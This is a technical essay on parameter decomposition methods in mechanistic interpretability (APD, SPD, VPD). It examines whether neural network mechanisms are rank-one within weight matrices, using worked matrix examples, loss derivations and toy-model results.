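# Whether elementary neural network mechanisms are rank-one in weight space

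## Rank-one matrices and the question of what counts as one mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its output. A network stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, that encodes what it has computed so far about the input. It multiplies this vector by a weight matrix, usually applies a nonlinear function, and passes the result on. To reverse-engineer a network, researchers have to divide its matrices into parts small enough to study one at a time, but the matrices don't show where to divide them.

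Parameter decomposition methods make that cut in the weights themselves. They aim to recover the network's mechanisms, meaning the parts of its learned computation that it uses as units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) proposed the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in which every candidate mechanism is a vector as long as the network's whole list of parameters. Two successors, Stochastic and adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (SPD and VPD), instead split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices and leave grouping them until afterwards. This choice may be only a convenience, or it may match the size of the elementary mechanisms that networks learn.

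### What a rank-one matrix does

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A 768 × 768 matrix can have any rank up to 768. A rank-one matrix maps every input to a multiple of one fixed vector. Any such matrix is the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors, so the entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. Applied to an activation vector x, it gives u multiplied by the dot product v·x. The vector v is the read direction, because the output depends only on how far x points along v, and u is the write direction.

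The outer product of u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 2) is the matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). For the input x = (4, −1), the dot product v·x is 4 − 2 = 2, so the output is 2 × (3, 1) = (6, 2). Multiplying out the rows gives the same answer. For the input (2, −1), the dot product is zero and so is the output, so deleting the matrix from the network would change nothing downstream on that input.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), which introduced VPD, gives this as one of two ways parameters can have no effect on an input. In the other, the matrix produces an output, but a later neuron stays inactive and blocks its contribution. Whether a piece of a matrix matters on a given input therefore depends on that input and the rest of the network, as well as on the piece itself.

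Superposition breaks the obvious link between rank and the number of pieces. It occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes small interference between the features. The standard illustration is a toy model by Elhage and colleagues that compresses five input features into a two-dimensional space and then reconstructs them. The five features can settle at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then overlap by the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31, so reading one feature also picks up a faint trace of its neighbours. If the inputs are sparse, with few features present at a time, a threshold after the last matrix can remove most of these traces.

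### Why the existence of a split settles nothing

Every matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices, whether its entries are random numbers or the weights of a language model. This decomposition is not unique. If the matrix is UVᵀ, where U and V each have r columns, then it also equals (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible r-by-r matrix A, which gives a different set of rank-one pieces unless A only rescales or reorders the columns. Allowing more than r pieces makes even more decompositions possible. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights of a trained network alone do not determine which components correspond to mechanisms the model actually uses.

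What counts as one mechanism depends on which parts of the matrix each input uses. In the five-feature toy model, the matrix that compresses the features has two rows and five columns, so its rank is two. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way of splitting a matrix, would give two rank-one pieces, and almost every input would need both. Splitting the matrix by columns gives five rank-one pieces, but an input with a single feature present uses only one of them. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) ran SPD on this model with twenty pieces available. Five of them matched the five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and the other fifteen shrank to almost nothing. A method that allows no more pieces than the matrix's rank could not have found all five, which is why Braun and colleagues hold that singular value decomposition cannot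 identify mechanisms in superposition.

Requiring different components for different inputs is still too weak, as a counterexample from Bushnaq and colleagues shows. Each data point gets its own component, which reproduces the right output on that point and is declared active only there. One more component, never active, makes the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition uses a single component per input, but it is a lookup table of the training data, unrelated to how the network works. Ruling it out requires that inactive components be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, rather than only all at once. The lookup table fails this requirement because leaving on a few components that should be inactive makes the output wrong.

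### Three claims that are easy to run together

A researcher who decomposes a network into rank-one pieces may be committed to any of the following.

- Rank-one pieces are a cheap way to parametrize a decomposition (the cost claim).
- Every mechanism can be built by adding rank-one pieces together (the building claim).
- Each elementary mechanism is itself rank-one within any one weight matrix (the size claim).

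The stated reason for using rank-one pieces is efficiency. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey argued that full-rank components spanning every layer are wasteful if most components turn out to be low-rank and confined to a few layers. The language model decomposed with VPD has about 28 million parameters outside its embeddings, and the decomposition allowed for 38,912 pieces. If each piece were a vector over all 28 million parameters, the set would contain more than a trillion numbers. A rank-one piece of that model's largest matrices, which measure 768 by 3,072, takes 3,840 numbers, so the whole set fits into fewer than 150 million. Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, likewise say that moving to rank-one pieces made the approach more practical. These arguments concern efficiency, not how networks compute. The SPD paper calls strictly rank-one pieces "not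 necessary" and mentions, as an alternative, pieces that have one rank but span all the matrices at once.

The claim that mechanisms can be built from rank-one pieces is nearly trivial. A mechanism spread over several matrices is a list of matrices, each of which is a sum of rank-one pieces, and a piece of one matrix becomes a vector over the whole network if every other entry is set to zero. Before anyone tried this, Braun and colleagues suggested that if the true mechanisms have high rank, it may be possible to assemble them from low-rank parts. But algebra does not guarantee that pieces learned individually will carry enough information to show which of them belong together.

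Only the size claim is about the network, and it is a strong claim that the best theoretical reason for it does not establish. Braun and colleagues cite theories of computation in superposition on which a network can hold many components that do not disturb each other only if those components are of low rank or sit in few layers. Nothing in these theories implies that components of rank two or five should be rarer than those of rank one. Rank also depends on how a network is laid out. Braun and colleagues point out that a computation spread over several layers may have a higher rank than essentially the same computation performed in a single layer. The claim therefore needs the qualification "within any one weight matrix", because otherwise it would be partly about architecture.

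The claim that a weight matrix can be split into rank-one pieces is easily confused with the stronger claim that each mechanism is rank-one. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, introduce the rank-one pieces as "each implementing a single functional role", which sounds like the stronger claim. In their appendix, however, they say that some mechanisms have intrinsically higher rank. Their method represents each of these as several rank-one pieces, which are individually meaningless because only their sum is fixed. Cao and colleagues avoid the confusion by defining a mechanism as a read direction, a write direction and a gate that determines when the piece is in use, so the matrix is only part of the mechanism.

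### A working test of elementarity

A mechanism of rank two or fifty could be a counterexample to the size claim, or it could be several mechanisms side by side. A workable way to decide is to call a computation of rank r elementary if it cannot be split so that, on some inputs, one piece can be removed while the output still depends on the rest.

The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) doubles the first coordinate and triples the second. If every input has the form (a, 0) or (0, b), the matrix splits into a doubling piece and a tripling piece, and one of them is idle on each input. These are two rank-one mechanisms. Now suppose that the inputs point in all directions of the plane and that later layers use the whole output. A piece with read direction v is then idle only on inputs perpendicular to v, which are too rare to matter. No split produces pieces that are often idle, so the matrix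 is one elementary computation of rank two.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also found that the number of ranks recovered from the same matrix can depend on the inputs. They decomposed a version of the five-feature toy model with a two-by-two identity matrix in the middle as a stand-in for a rank-two mechanism. With one of the five features as the only target, they recovered a single rank-one part of the identity. With three features as targets, they recovered both ranks. The reliability of a finding that a mechanism is rank-one therefore depends on the range of inputs used.

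A rank-one matrix can fail the test too. The matrix from the earlier example, with read direction (1, 2), is the sum of a piece that reads (1, 0) and a piece that reads (0, 2). If every input has the form (a, 0) or (0, b), the two pieces are never used together, so the matrix contains two mechanisms that share a write direction.

The test needs two clarifications. First, adding a piece to one part of a split and subtracting it from another does not make a new mechanism, because the two changes only cancel each other. Second, "depends" needs a tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the pieces of the VPD decomposition lie on a continuous scale from affecting the output a great deal to hardly affecting it at all.

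The test is an interpretation of the ablation experiments, in which researchers scale pieces down and check whether the output is preserved. The papers don't give it as a definition, and they are more cautious. For Braun and colleagues, components count as mechanisms to the extent that they sum to the original weights, as few as possible are used on any given input, and each is as simple as possible, meaning that it spans few ranks and few layers. Low rank is therefore part of what they look for, so finding it is weaker evidence than it seems. The VPD paper disclaims any strong presupposition about what a mechanism is, but it does assume that a typical network leaves some of its mechanisms unused on any given input, or at least uses them unequally. If that were false, the test would identify the entire network as a single elementary computation.

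It is unclear whether language models have individual mechanisms for the test to find. Researchers usually know, or have good reason to expect, what the right answer is in a toy model, but not in a language model. Braun and colleagues speak of a network's individual mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist", and Bushnaq and colleagues note that one would first have to "accept philosophically" that networks outside the toy setting have them. Someone who doubts this can still accept the cost claim in full, but would have to judge the size claim by how useful it is as a description of a language model, rather than as true or false.

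### What would count for and against each claim

The efficiency claim rests mostly on arithmetic. Worse decompositions from rank-one pieces than from whole components would undermine it. This might happen because VPD varies two pieces independently even when they together form a rank-two component. It therefore requires the output to be preserved under a two-dimensional family of ablations when a one-dimensional family would be enough. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether this does substantial harm.

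The building claim is always true as algebra, but its practical version could be false. The practical version would be supported if the pieces of a known higher-rank mechanism were reliably used on the same inputs and added up to that mechanism. A mechanism would be a counterexample if its pieces had nothing observable in common by which to group them, for instance because they act at different positions in a text.

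A successful rank-one decomposition is no evidence that mechanisms are rank-one, because the method can only produce rank-one pieces. Better evidence would be that different pieces of the same matrix are used on different inputs, that the same pieces appear when training is repeated from a different random seed, and that changing a piece has the effect its directions predict. Vigouroux and Sharkey obtained evidence of the last kind when they swapped write directions between pieces in a 12-block language model, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd".

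A counterexample to the size claim would be a set of pieces in one matrix that are always used together over a wide range of inputs, and whose individual directions vary from run to run while their sum stays the same. Neither property is enough alone, because incomplete training also produces the variation, and pieces that are always used together may be distinct mechanisms that no input in the data activates separately. A single clear case would refute the size claim as a universal claim, but not the weaker claim that most elementary mechanisms are rank-one. Only a count in real networks could settle that.

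## How weights are split into rank-one subcomponents and tested by ablation

Counting rank-one subcomponents reveals little about a network's mechanisms unless we know how training produced them and when one counts as in use. APD, SPD and VPD all leave the original network unchanged and train a second set of parameters that must sum to its weights. APD allows components of any rank but penalizes higher rank. SPD and VPD allow only rank-one subcomponents within each matrix, which changes what their losses can measure.

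### APD and its penalty on rank

Each component in APD has one entry for every parameter of the network. Braun and colleagues train the components on three losses. One of these, the faithfulness loss, is the mean squared difference between the network's parameters and the sum of the components.

To compute the minimality loss, APD estimates which components the network uses on a given input. It does this with gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each parameter changes. For each output number, APD multiplies the gradient by the component entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a first-order estimate of how much that output would change without the component. The component's attribution is the root mean square of these estimates over all outputs. APD then adds up only the k components with the highest attributions, runs the input through the network again with that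 sum as its weights, and trains those components to reproduce the original output.

The simplicity loss would ideally be the total rank of the matrices in the components that an input uses. But rank is a whole number, so it doesn't provide a useful gradient for training, and Braun and colleagues use singular values instead. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The loss raises each singular value to a power p between 0 and 1 and adds up the results, a quantity known as the spectral or Schatten p-norm. With p = 0.5, a matrix with singular values 4 and 0 has a loss of 2, while one with singular values 2 and 2 has a loss of about 2.83. This penalizes higher rank, but a component can still have rank two or fifty if that reduces the other losses enough.

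This loss also falls when a singular value merely shrinks. In the toy model of superposition, APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were only about 0.9 times the right length. Braun and colleagues suspected a trade-off between the simplicity and minimality losses. Bushnaq and colleagues later described a conflict with faithfulness as well, because shrunken components no longer sum to the original weights and other components have to make up the difference.

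The more obvious problem is memory, since each component takes up as much as the network itself, and in the worst case the total grows with the square of the number of parameters. Attributions also take a lot of computation, because they need one backward pass through the network for every output number. They can be misleading as well. If an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text) already puts nearly all its attention on one position, its gradients are close to zero even when removing the head would matter a great deal.

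The researcher also has to choose k before knowing how many components an input needs. Braun and colleagues set a total for each batch of inputs. When the total exceeded the number of features present in a batch, the computation for one feature spread over several components. In a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, some components also computed part of a second function. Preliminary work supported several remedies, including forcing the components to be rank-one, which also saves memory.

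### SPD step by step

SPD begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

The researcher sets the number of subcomponents in advance, and it can exceed the matrix's rank, as superposition requires. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD, with the subcomponents in place of the components:

faithfulness loss = (1/N) Σ (W − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ)²

The outer sum runs over every entry of every matrix, and N is the number of parameters.

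SPD then assigns each subcomponent a causal importance gᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 for each input x. If gᵢ(x) is 0, scaling the subcomponent by any factor from 0 to 1, alone or together with other unimportant ones, should leave the output unchanged. A subcomponent with importance 1 must not be scaled down. Measuring gᵢ directly would require testing infinitely many combinations of scaling factors, so SPD trains a separate small network to predict it for each subcomponent. Each network has one hidden layer, and its only input is the dot product of the read direction vᵢ with the incoming activation vector. SPD clips the network's output to between 0 and 1.

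The prediction determines how far SPD may ablate the subcomponent. For each one, SPD draws a random number rᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes the ablation mask

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ

so an importance of 0.2 allows any mask from 0.2 to 1, and an importance of 1 allows only a mask of 1. The masked matrix W′ = Σᵢ mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ takes the place of W, and the reconstruction loss compares the two outputs:

reconstruction loss = D( f(x | W′), f(x | W) )

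f(x | W) is the network's output on x with weights W. D is the squared error for the toy models and the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, for language models. In principle the loss is an average over many draws of the masks, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per training step was enough. They add a second reconstruction loss that masks only one matrix at a time, because masking all the matrices at once makes training noisy.

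On these losses alone, the predictor could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input and never make a mistake. The minimality loss rules this out by charging for importance:

minimality loss = Σᵢ |gᵢ(x)|ᵖ

The sum covers all subcomponents in all matrices, and p is a positive number unrelated to the exponent in APD's penalty. Training minimises a weighted sum of these losses.

A simplified case shows how the reconstruction and minimality losses together determine g. Suppose that one subcomponent adds an amount s to a single output number, that D is the squared error, and that the minimality loss is g times a weight β. If the mask is uniform between g and 1, the expected squared error is s²(1 − g)²/3. The sum of the two losses is lowest at g = 1 − 3β/(2s²), or at g = 0 if this expression is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues used β = 0.003 for the five-feature toy model. With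 that weight, a subcomponent that adds 2 to the output gets an importance of 0.999, and one that adds less than about 0.067 gets an importance of zero.

Whether a mechanism counts as used therefore depends on β as well as on the network. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that any β just above zero would be enough if unused mechanisms had no effect on the output and training involved no noise or rounding error. Superposition breaks the first condition, because mechanisms that an input does not use still affect the output slightly.

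SPD also tests more ablations than APD did. APD removed all the components outside the top k together and checked only that result. SPD removes unimportant subcomponents by random amounts, so during training it samples from all the combinations that should leave the output unchanged. Every subcomponent receives gradients in almost every step and can be corrected if it is wrong, whereas APD passed gradients only to the k components it had selected.

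### What fixing the rank replaced

SPD has no simplicity loss. Each subcomponent is a rank-one part of a single weight matrix from the start, so Bushnaq and colleagues saw no need to optimize for simplicity. This leaves one less coefficient to tune. It also removes the pressure that shrank APD's components, because the minimality loss acts on the importances and not on the size of the weights. The importances can still come out slightly too low, but this does little harm, because an importance of 0.95 permits scaling the subcomponent down by five percent without requiring it.

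The minimality loss in effect replaces the old penalty. Ideally, APD would minimise the total rank of the components in use. If every importance is either 0 or 1, SPD's minimality loss is the number of rank-one pieces in use, which is the same total unless a component contains redundant pieces. Splitting a piece into two halves would then raise its contribution to the loss from one to two, because the output needs both halves whenever it needed the whole.

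Splitting weights into rank-one subcomponents makes it harder to determine a mechanism's rank. APD could represent a rank-fifty mechanism as one component with a large simplicity penalty. SPD's training losses are the same for one rank-fifty mechanism as for fifty rank-one mechanisms that happen to be used on the same inputs. These cases can only be distinguished after training, by checking whether the subcomponents are ever used separately, so SPD uses a later clustering step to decide which subcomponents form a component.

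### A test with a rank-one answer

The toy model of superposition computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W is the compressing matrix, its transpose Wᵀ expands the features again, and b is a list of constants that shifts the result. In Bushnaq and colleagues' version, each feature is present with probability 0.05 and then has a strength between 0 and 1.

The expected answer is the split by columns described earlier, in which the mechanism of feature j is the matrix W with every column except the j-th set to zero. This matrix is the outer product of the j-th column and a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so it has rank one.

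Researchers have decomposed two sizes of this model, one with 5 features in 2 dimensions and one with 40 features in 10. For each, they compare every column of W with the same column of the best-matching piece. They report the cosine similarity between the two columns and the length ratio, which is the length of the piece's column divided by the length of W's column. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both.

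| Model | Method | Mean cosine similarity | Mean length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD matched the columns almost exactly, across different random seeds and with less tuning than APD. APD was brittle on the smaller model. To make it work, Braun and colleagues had to compute attributions from the decomposed weights instead of the original ones, a change that did not help in other settings. They attribute the brittleness to strong interference between five features in two dimensions.

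A single component equal to the whole of W would also score 1 on both measures, because the measures use only the matching column and ignore the rest of the component. This is not much of a concern for SPD on the five-feature model. Every column of a rank-one matrix is parallel to its write direction, and no two columns of the pentagon are parallel, so each subcomponent can match only one column and five matches require five subcomponents. For APD, the scores do not show that the components are separate. The evidence for that comes from plots of the individual components, which show that each component corresponds to one column.

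APD's result is less accurate than SPD's but is better evidence about rank. APD's components could have had a higher rank and still came close to the rank-one columns, although the simplicity loss pushed them toward low rank. SPD could only return rank-one components. The model is an easy test, because each feature enters along its own axis and each column of W can be inactive independently of the others. The test shows that SPD recovers rank-one mechanisms when they are present, including when there are four times as many mechanisms as dimensions.

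### Adversarial masks and the leftover matrix

Random masks were too weak a test for language models. Every permitted combination of masks must preserve the output, but the reconstruction loss in SPD measures the average error over random combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions on random masks alone, they could find masks that produced much larger errors.

For example, suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output number, half with each sign, so that their total is zero. Masks drawn at random from 0 to 1 typically change this total by about 0.03. Masks that keep all the positive contributions and remove all the negative ones change it by 0.5, about 17 times as much, but random draws will almost never produce such masks.

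VPD searches for such combinations with an adversarial optimizer, which adjusts the numbers rᵢ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible while keeping them between 0 and 1. Training then changes the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the resulting error. Bushnaq and colleagues keep a second loss that uses random masks, mainly to stop training from stalling early on.

An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, however. As the example illustrates, networks in superposition contain many small contributions that cancel on average, and an adversary that can select them by sign would make nearly every circuit look important. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of rᵢ on every input in a batch, so it can exploit only flaws that affect many inputs. In training they use a substitute that takes less compute, in which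 the adversary's values carry over from one batch to the next and are updated three times per step. They acknowledge that they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be. The number of subcomponents that count as important therefore depends partly on the adversary's strength, because a stronger adversary will find more of them.

VPD also replaces SPD's many small importance predictors with a single large transformer, the type of network behind language models, which reads the activations at all the decomposed matrices and all positions in the text. The exponent p in the minimality loss falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss at p = 2 but about 0.4 at p = 0.4, so by the end the loss is much closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. A further penalty on how often each subcomponent is important discourages subcomponents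 that hold several mechanisms.

Finally, VPD accounts for whatever the subcomponents leave out. For each matrix it defines a Delta term

Δ = W − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

so that the subcomponents and Δ always add up to exactly W. Unlike a subcomponent, Δ may have any rank. But VPD fixes its causal importance at zero, which means that the output has to survive removing Δ, in whole or in part, on every input. An additional loss keeps its entries small.

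Without this requirement, the leftover, Δ, could contain a high-rank mechanism. This is possible in practice because VPD used only 512 subcomponents for each 768-by-768 query and key matrix in its language model. (These matrices determine which positions attend to which.) Since 512 rank-one matrices add up to a rank of at most 512, Δ must have a rank of at least 256 if the original matrix has full rank. VPD describes the part of the matrix that affects the output in rank-one terms, and the rest can be high-rank as long as the model can do without it. When Bushnaq and colleagues dropped Δ and left all subcomponents at full strength, the model's prediction loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72.

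### Why one rank and not five

The stated reason for making the pieces rank-one is to save memory. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one piece of it can be stored as two vectors with 1,536 numbers in total, which is 384 times fewer. VPD allowed 1,024 pieces for each value and output matrix of this size in attention. Those pieces take about 1.6 million numbers per matrix, while storing them as full matrices would take 604 million.

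This argument supports low rank in general, not rank one in particular. A rank-five subcomponent would need 7,680 numbers, still about 77 times fewer than the full matrix. A somewhat higher rank would have been feasible, since the subcomponents are not the largest part of VPD. With the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the transformer that predicts the importances has more than 500 million weights, while all the subcomponents together need roughly 120 million numbers.

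The better argument for a limit of exactly one is that only rank-one subcomponents cannot be split further by rank, which makes the simplicity loss unnecessary. If subcomponents could have rank five, the minimality loss would penalize one containing five unrelated mechanisms no more than one containing a single mechanism. Separating those mechanisms would again require a simplicity loss, and penalizing singular values would bring back the shrinkage that SPD had eliminated.

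Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues no longer think that the limit guarantees simplicity. By the time of VPD, they described it as insufficient on its own, since several independent mechanisms can sum to a rank-one matrix. They describe both the rank limit and the penalty on frequent use as proxies, see no reason to think these are the best choice, and say that finding a general measure of a computation's simplicity is an open problem. This is weaker than claiming that elementary mechanisms are rank-one.

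In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues mentioned an alternative in which each subcomponent spans all the matrices and has rank one in each. In the four-layer language model that VPD decomposed, such a subcomponent would have a pair of vectors for each of 24 matrices, or 55,296 numbers, which is still tiny beside the model's 28 million non-embedding parameters. It would have a single causal importance, so one subcomponent could capture a mechanism spread over several layers. The minimality loss would no longer favour mechanisms that sit in one layer, a bias that Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in both APD and SPD. But it would also stop penalising each additional layer, so two unrelated rank-one matrices in different layers could end up in the same subcomponent if the model uses them on the same inputs. A mechanism with rank two in one matrix would still need two subcomponents.

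## Linear maps and multi-dimensional features that need more than one rank

If every input needs an entire weight matrix, SPD's minimality loss gives no basis for splitting it, and any rank-one split reflects the method more than the network. Such matrices are the most direct challenge to the size claim. They occur in toy models that contain plain linear maps, and could occur in language models wherever a single feature takes two or more dimensions.

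### How many splits a linear map has

A matrix W = UVᵀ of rank r also equals (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible r-by-r matrix A, because AA⁻¹ is the identity. The columns of UA are new write directions, and the rows of A⁻¹Vᵀ are new read directions. Every split of W into r rank-one pieces arises this way, because the write directions of any such split must span the same r-dimensional output space. Of the r² free parameters in A, r only rescale, lengthening a write direction and shortening its read direction without changing the piece. The other r² − r change the pieces themselves, which leaves 2 free parameters for a map of rank two and 2,450 for a map of rank fifty.

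Take the 2 × 2 identity. The obvious split has one piece that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second. Now let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that A⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The new split is

I = (1, 0)(1, −1)ᵀ + (1, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

The identity map on two coordinates can be split into two rank-one pieces in more than one way. The obvious split has one piece for each coordinate, so the input (3, 2) gives (3, 0) + (0, 2). In another split, one piece reads the first coordinate minus the second and writes the result to the first coordinate, while the other reads the second coordinate and writes it to both, which gives (1, 0) + (2, 2). Singular value decomposition doesn't single out one split, because both singular values of the identity are 1 and any two perpendicular directions work equally well.

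The inputs can determine which split of the same matrix is right. If every input has the form (a, 0) or (0, b), the obvious split is right, because one of its pieces outputs zero on each input and no other split does as well. If every input has the form (a, 0) or (b, b), the odd-looking split is right, because the piece that reads (1, −1) outputs zero on (b, b) and the piece that reads (0, 1) outputs zero on (a, 0).

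This works neatly because the number of input directions equals the rank. More generally, suppose inputs arrive one at a time along N directions in an r-dimensional space, and any r of these directions are linearly independent. A read direction can be perpendicular to at most r − 1 of them. When N = r, each piece can respond to one direction and ignore the others, and only one split achieves this. When N is larger, each piece must respond to at least N − r + 1 directions. When the inputs fill the space in every direction, minimality gives no reason to prefer one split over another.

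### A superposition model with an identity matrix in the middle

Bushnaq and colleagues built a test of this into the toy model of superposition by adding an identity matrix between the compressing and the expanding step:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

In the smaller version, with five features in two dimensions, W should again split into five subcomponents, one per column, but I should split into only two because the vectors that reach it lie in a plane. In the larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the prediction was 40 subcomponents for W and 10 for I.

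SPD found these numbers in both versions. In the smaller model, two subcomponents summed to the identity matrix, and the rest shrank to almost nothing. SPD recovered the columns of W with a mean cosine similarity of 1.000 in both versions and mean length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. APD failed to find the mechanisms of this model.

The experiment was motivated by a problem called feature splitting. Many interpretability methods fit a dictionary of directions to a network's activations, and a larger dictionary tends to yield more and finer features. The problem is clearest in a layer that only applies a linear map. A transcoder, which approximates a layer with a dictionary of units that each switch on for certain inputs, can always add units that cover narrower sets of inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SPD cannot gain anything this way, because the additional pieces would no longer sum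 to the original weights.

A small calculation with the pentagon supports them. Let d₁ to d₅ be unit vectors that point to its corners. The five matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ, one for each feature, add up to 2.5 times the identity, so each has to be scaled down to 0.4 dᵢdᵢᵀ for the sum to equal the identity. On the input d₁, the piece for feature 1 then supplies only 40 percent of the output, and the four pieces meant for the other features supply the remaining 60 percent. Reproducing d₁ therefore takes all five pieces, although two rank-one pieces are enough to build the identity in the plane. A transcoder avoids this problem because its units have thresholds and their weights don't have to add up to any particular matrix.

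The same geometry explains why Vigouroux and Sharkey recovered only one rank of this identity matrix with a single target feature. Inputs with only one feature lie on a single line, and one rank is enough to copy any point on that line.

So SPD splits the identity into two pieces, which is no more than its rank, but neither piece corresponds to anything in the task. This is a counterexample to the universal form of the size claim, though an artificial one, because the researchers inserted the identity matrix themselves. It shows how SPD handles a map that acts as a whole, but not whether networks learn such maps. The evidence on that question starts with a model that gave a somewhat surprising result.

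### One hundred pieces on the way in, one block on the way out

In the toy model of compressed computation, which Braun and colleagues introduced with APD, a network with only 50 neurons receives 100 features, each a number x between −1 and 1, and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each. Most features are zero on any given input. A fixed random matrix embeds the features in 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads out the answers. A residual connection adds the embedded input to the neurons' output, so the neurons only have to supply ReLU(x). The matrix W_in maps the 1,000 dimensions to the neurons, and W_out maps the neurons back to the 1,000 dimensions.

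Bushnaq and colleagues expected W_in to split by feature, with each piece connecting one feature to many neurons. They were unsure whether W_out would contain one mechanism per function or be a single mechanism that carries the activity of all the neurons back at once, much like the inserted identity matrix.

SPD split W_in into 100 subcomponents, twice its maximum rank. When the researchers switched on a single feature at a strength of 0.75, only that feature's subcomponent of W_in became important. To check whether the subcomponents contained the right weights, they multiplied each feature's weight to each neuron by the weight from that neuron to the feature's output. The products were almost the same whether the first weight came from the matching subcomponent or from the whole of W_in.

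W_out split into 50 subcomponents, as many as its rank. A single feature made many subcomponents important at once, and their directions did not line up with individual features. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the subcomponents are in effect one rank-50 component, the entire matrix, and that their directions don't matter because only the subcomponents' sum does.

Both matrices have rank at most 50, so rank alone does not predict the outcome. The matrices differ in how crowded their inputs are. The 100 features reach W_in along nearly perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions, so a read direction can easily single out one of them. W_out receives the activity of 50 neurons, so 100 patterns of activity share 50 dimensions. If the patterns are in general position, a piece of W_out can produce exactly zero output for at most 49 of them.

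In principle, that would still allow a split in which each piece is inactive for about half of the features. SPD didn't find one, probably because it would need very finely tuned directions and because inputs with several features present would undermine the split. So "one component of rank 50" is a good description of what SPD returned, but not a proven property of the matrix.

The same task can also be spread over several layers. Braun and colleagues had divided the 50 neurons between two layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues added a model with 102 features and three layers of 17 neurons each. APD had worked poorly on models with more than two layers. In both models, each feature's function had one subcomponent in the input matrix of every layer. The mechanisms therefore span several matrices but are rank-one within each, as the size claim requires. The subcomponents of the output matrices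 all became important together, regardless of the feature. Bushnaq and colleagues describe them as a single component, with a total rank of 50 in the two-layer model and 51 in the three-layer model.

This output component has a rank of at most 50, 25 or 17 within any one matrix, depending on whether the neurons sit in one, two or three layers. The component does the same job each time, so these numbers illustrate how much rank depends on a network's layout. The results for several layers are less reliable because they varied with the random seed, and because the subcomponents' contributions in the two-layer model were systematically a little too large, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand.

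There is also less reason to join output subcomponents from different layers than from the same matrix. Within one matrix, A can redistribute parts among the subcomponents without changing their sum, but it cannot do this across layers because each matrix has its own fixed sum. Subcomponents in different layers are connected only in that all of them are needed on every input, which would also be true of two unrelated computations that are always active.

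### Why APD and SPD disagree about the output matrix

APD had divided W_out into 100 components, roughly one for each feature. Bushnaq and colleagues, three of whom also worked on APD, now think this was a mistake and attribute it to a poor choice of k, the number of components that APD keeps. Unlike some of APD's components, SPD's importances don't mix features, and SPD also reproduced the neurons' contributions more closely. Bushnaq and colleagues also say the new result fits better with a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time.

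But SPD can also produce a decomposition close to APD's. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the coefficient of the minimality loss too high, W_out split into about one subcomponent per feature, many of which also had small importances for other features. The importance of a subcomponent for its own feature fell far below 1, and the reconstruction losses were high. When they set the coefficient too low, a single feature made many subcomponents of W_in important.

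A simplified example shows how one matrix can give both answers. Without the random embedding, W_out has 100 rows, one for each output. Any matrix can be split exactly by rows, so that piece i uses the i-th row and writes only to output i. If only feature 1 is present, piece 1 carries the wanted answer, and the other 99 pieces carry whatever the network sends to the other outputs. These stray outputs are not zero, because the features share neurons. If they were zero, the split by rows would be ideal, since each feature would need one piece instead of fifty.

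SPD trains its pieces to reproduce the network's actual output, including its stray parts, so ablating the 99 pieces causes an error. This error outweighs the reduction in minimality loss only when the minimality coefficient is low. Partial importances lower the split's minimality loss further. If the exponent in that loss is 2, 99 pieces with an importance of 0.1 add only 0.99 to it, while 50 pieces that are fully on add 50.

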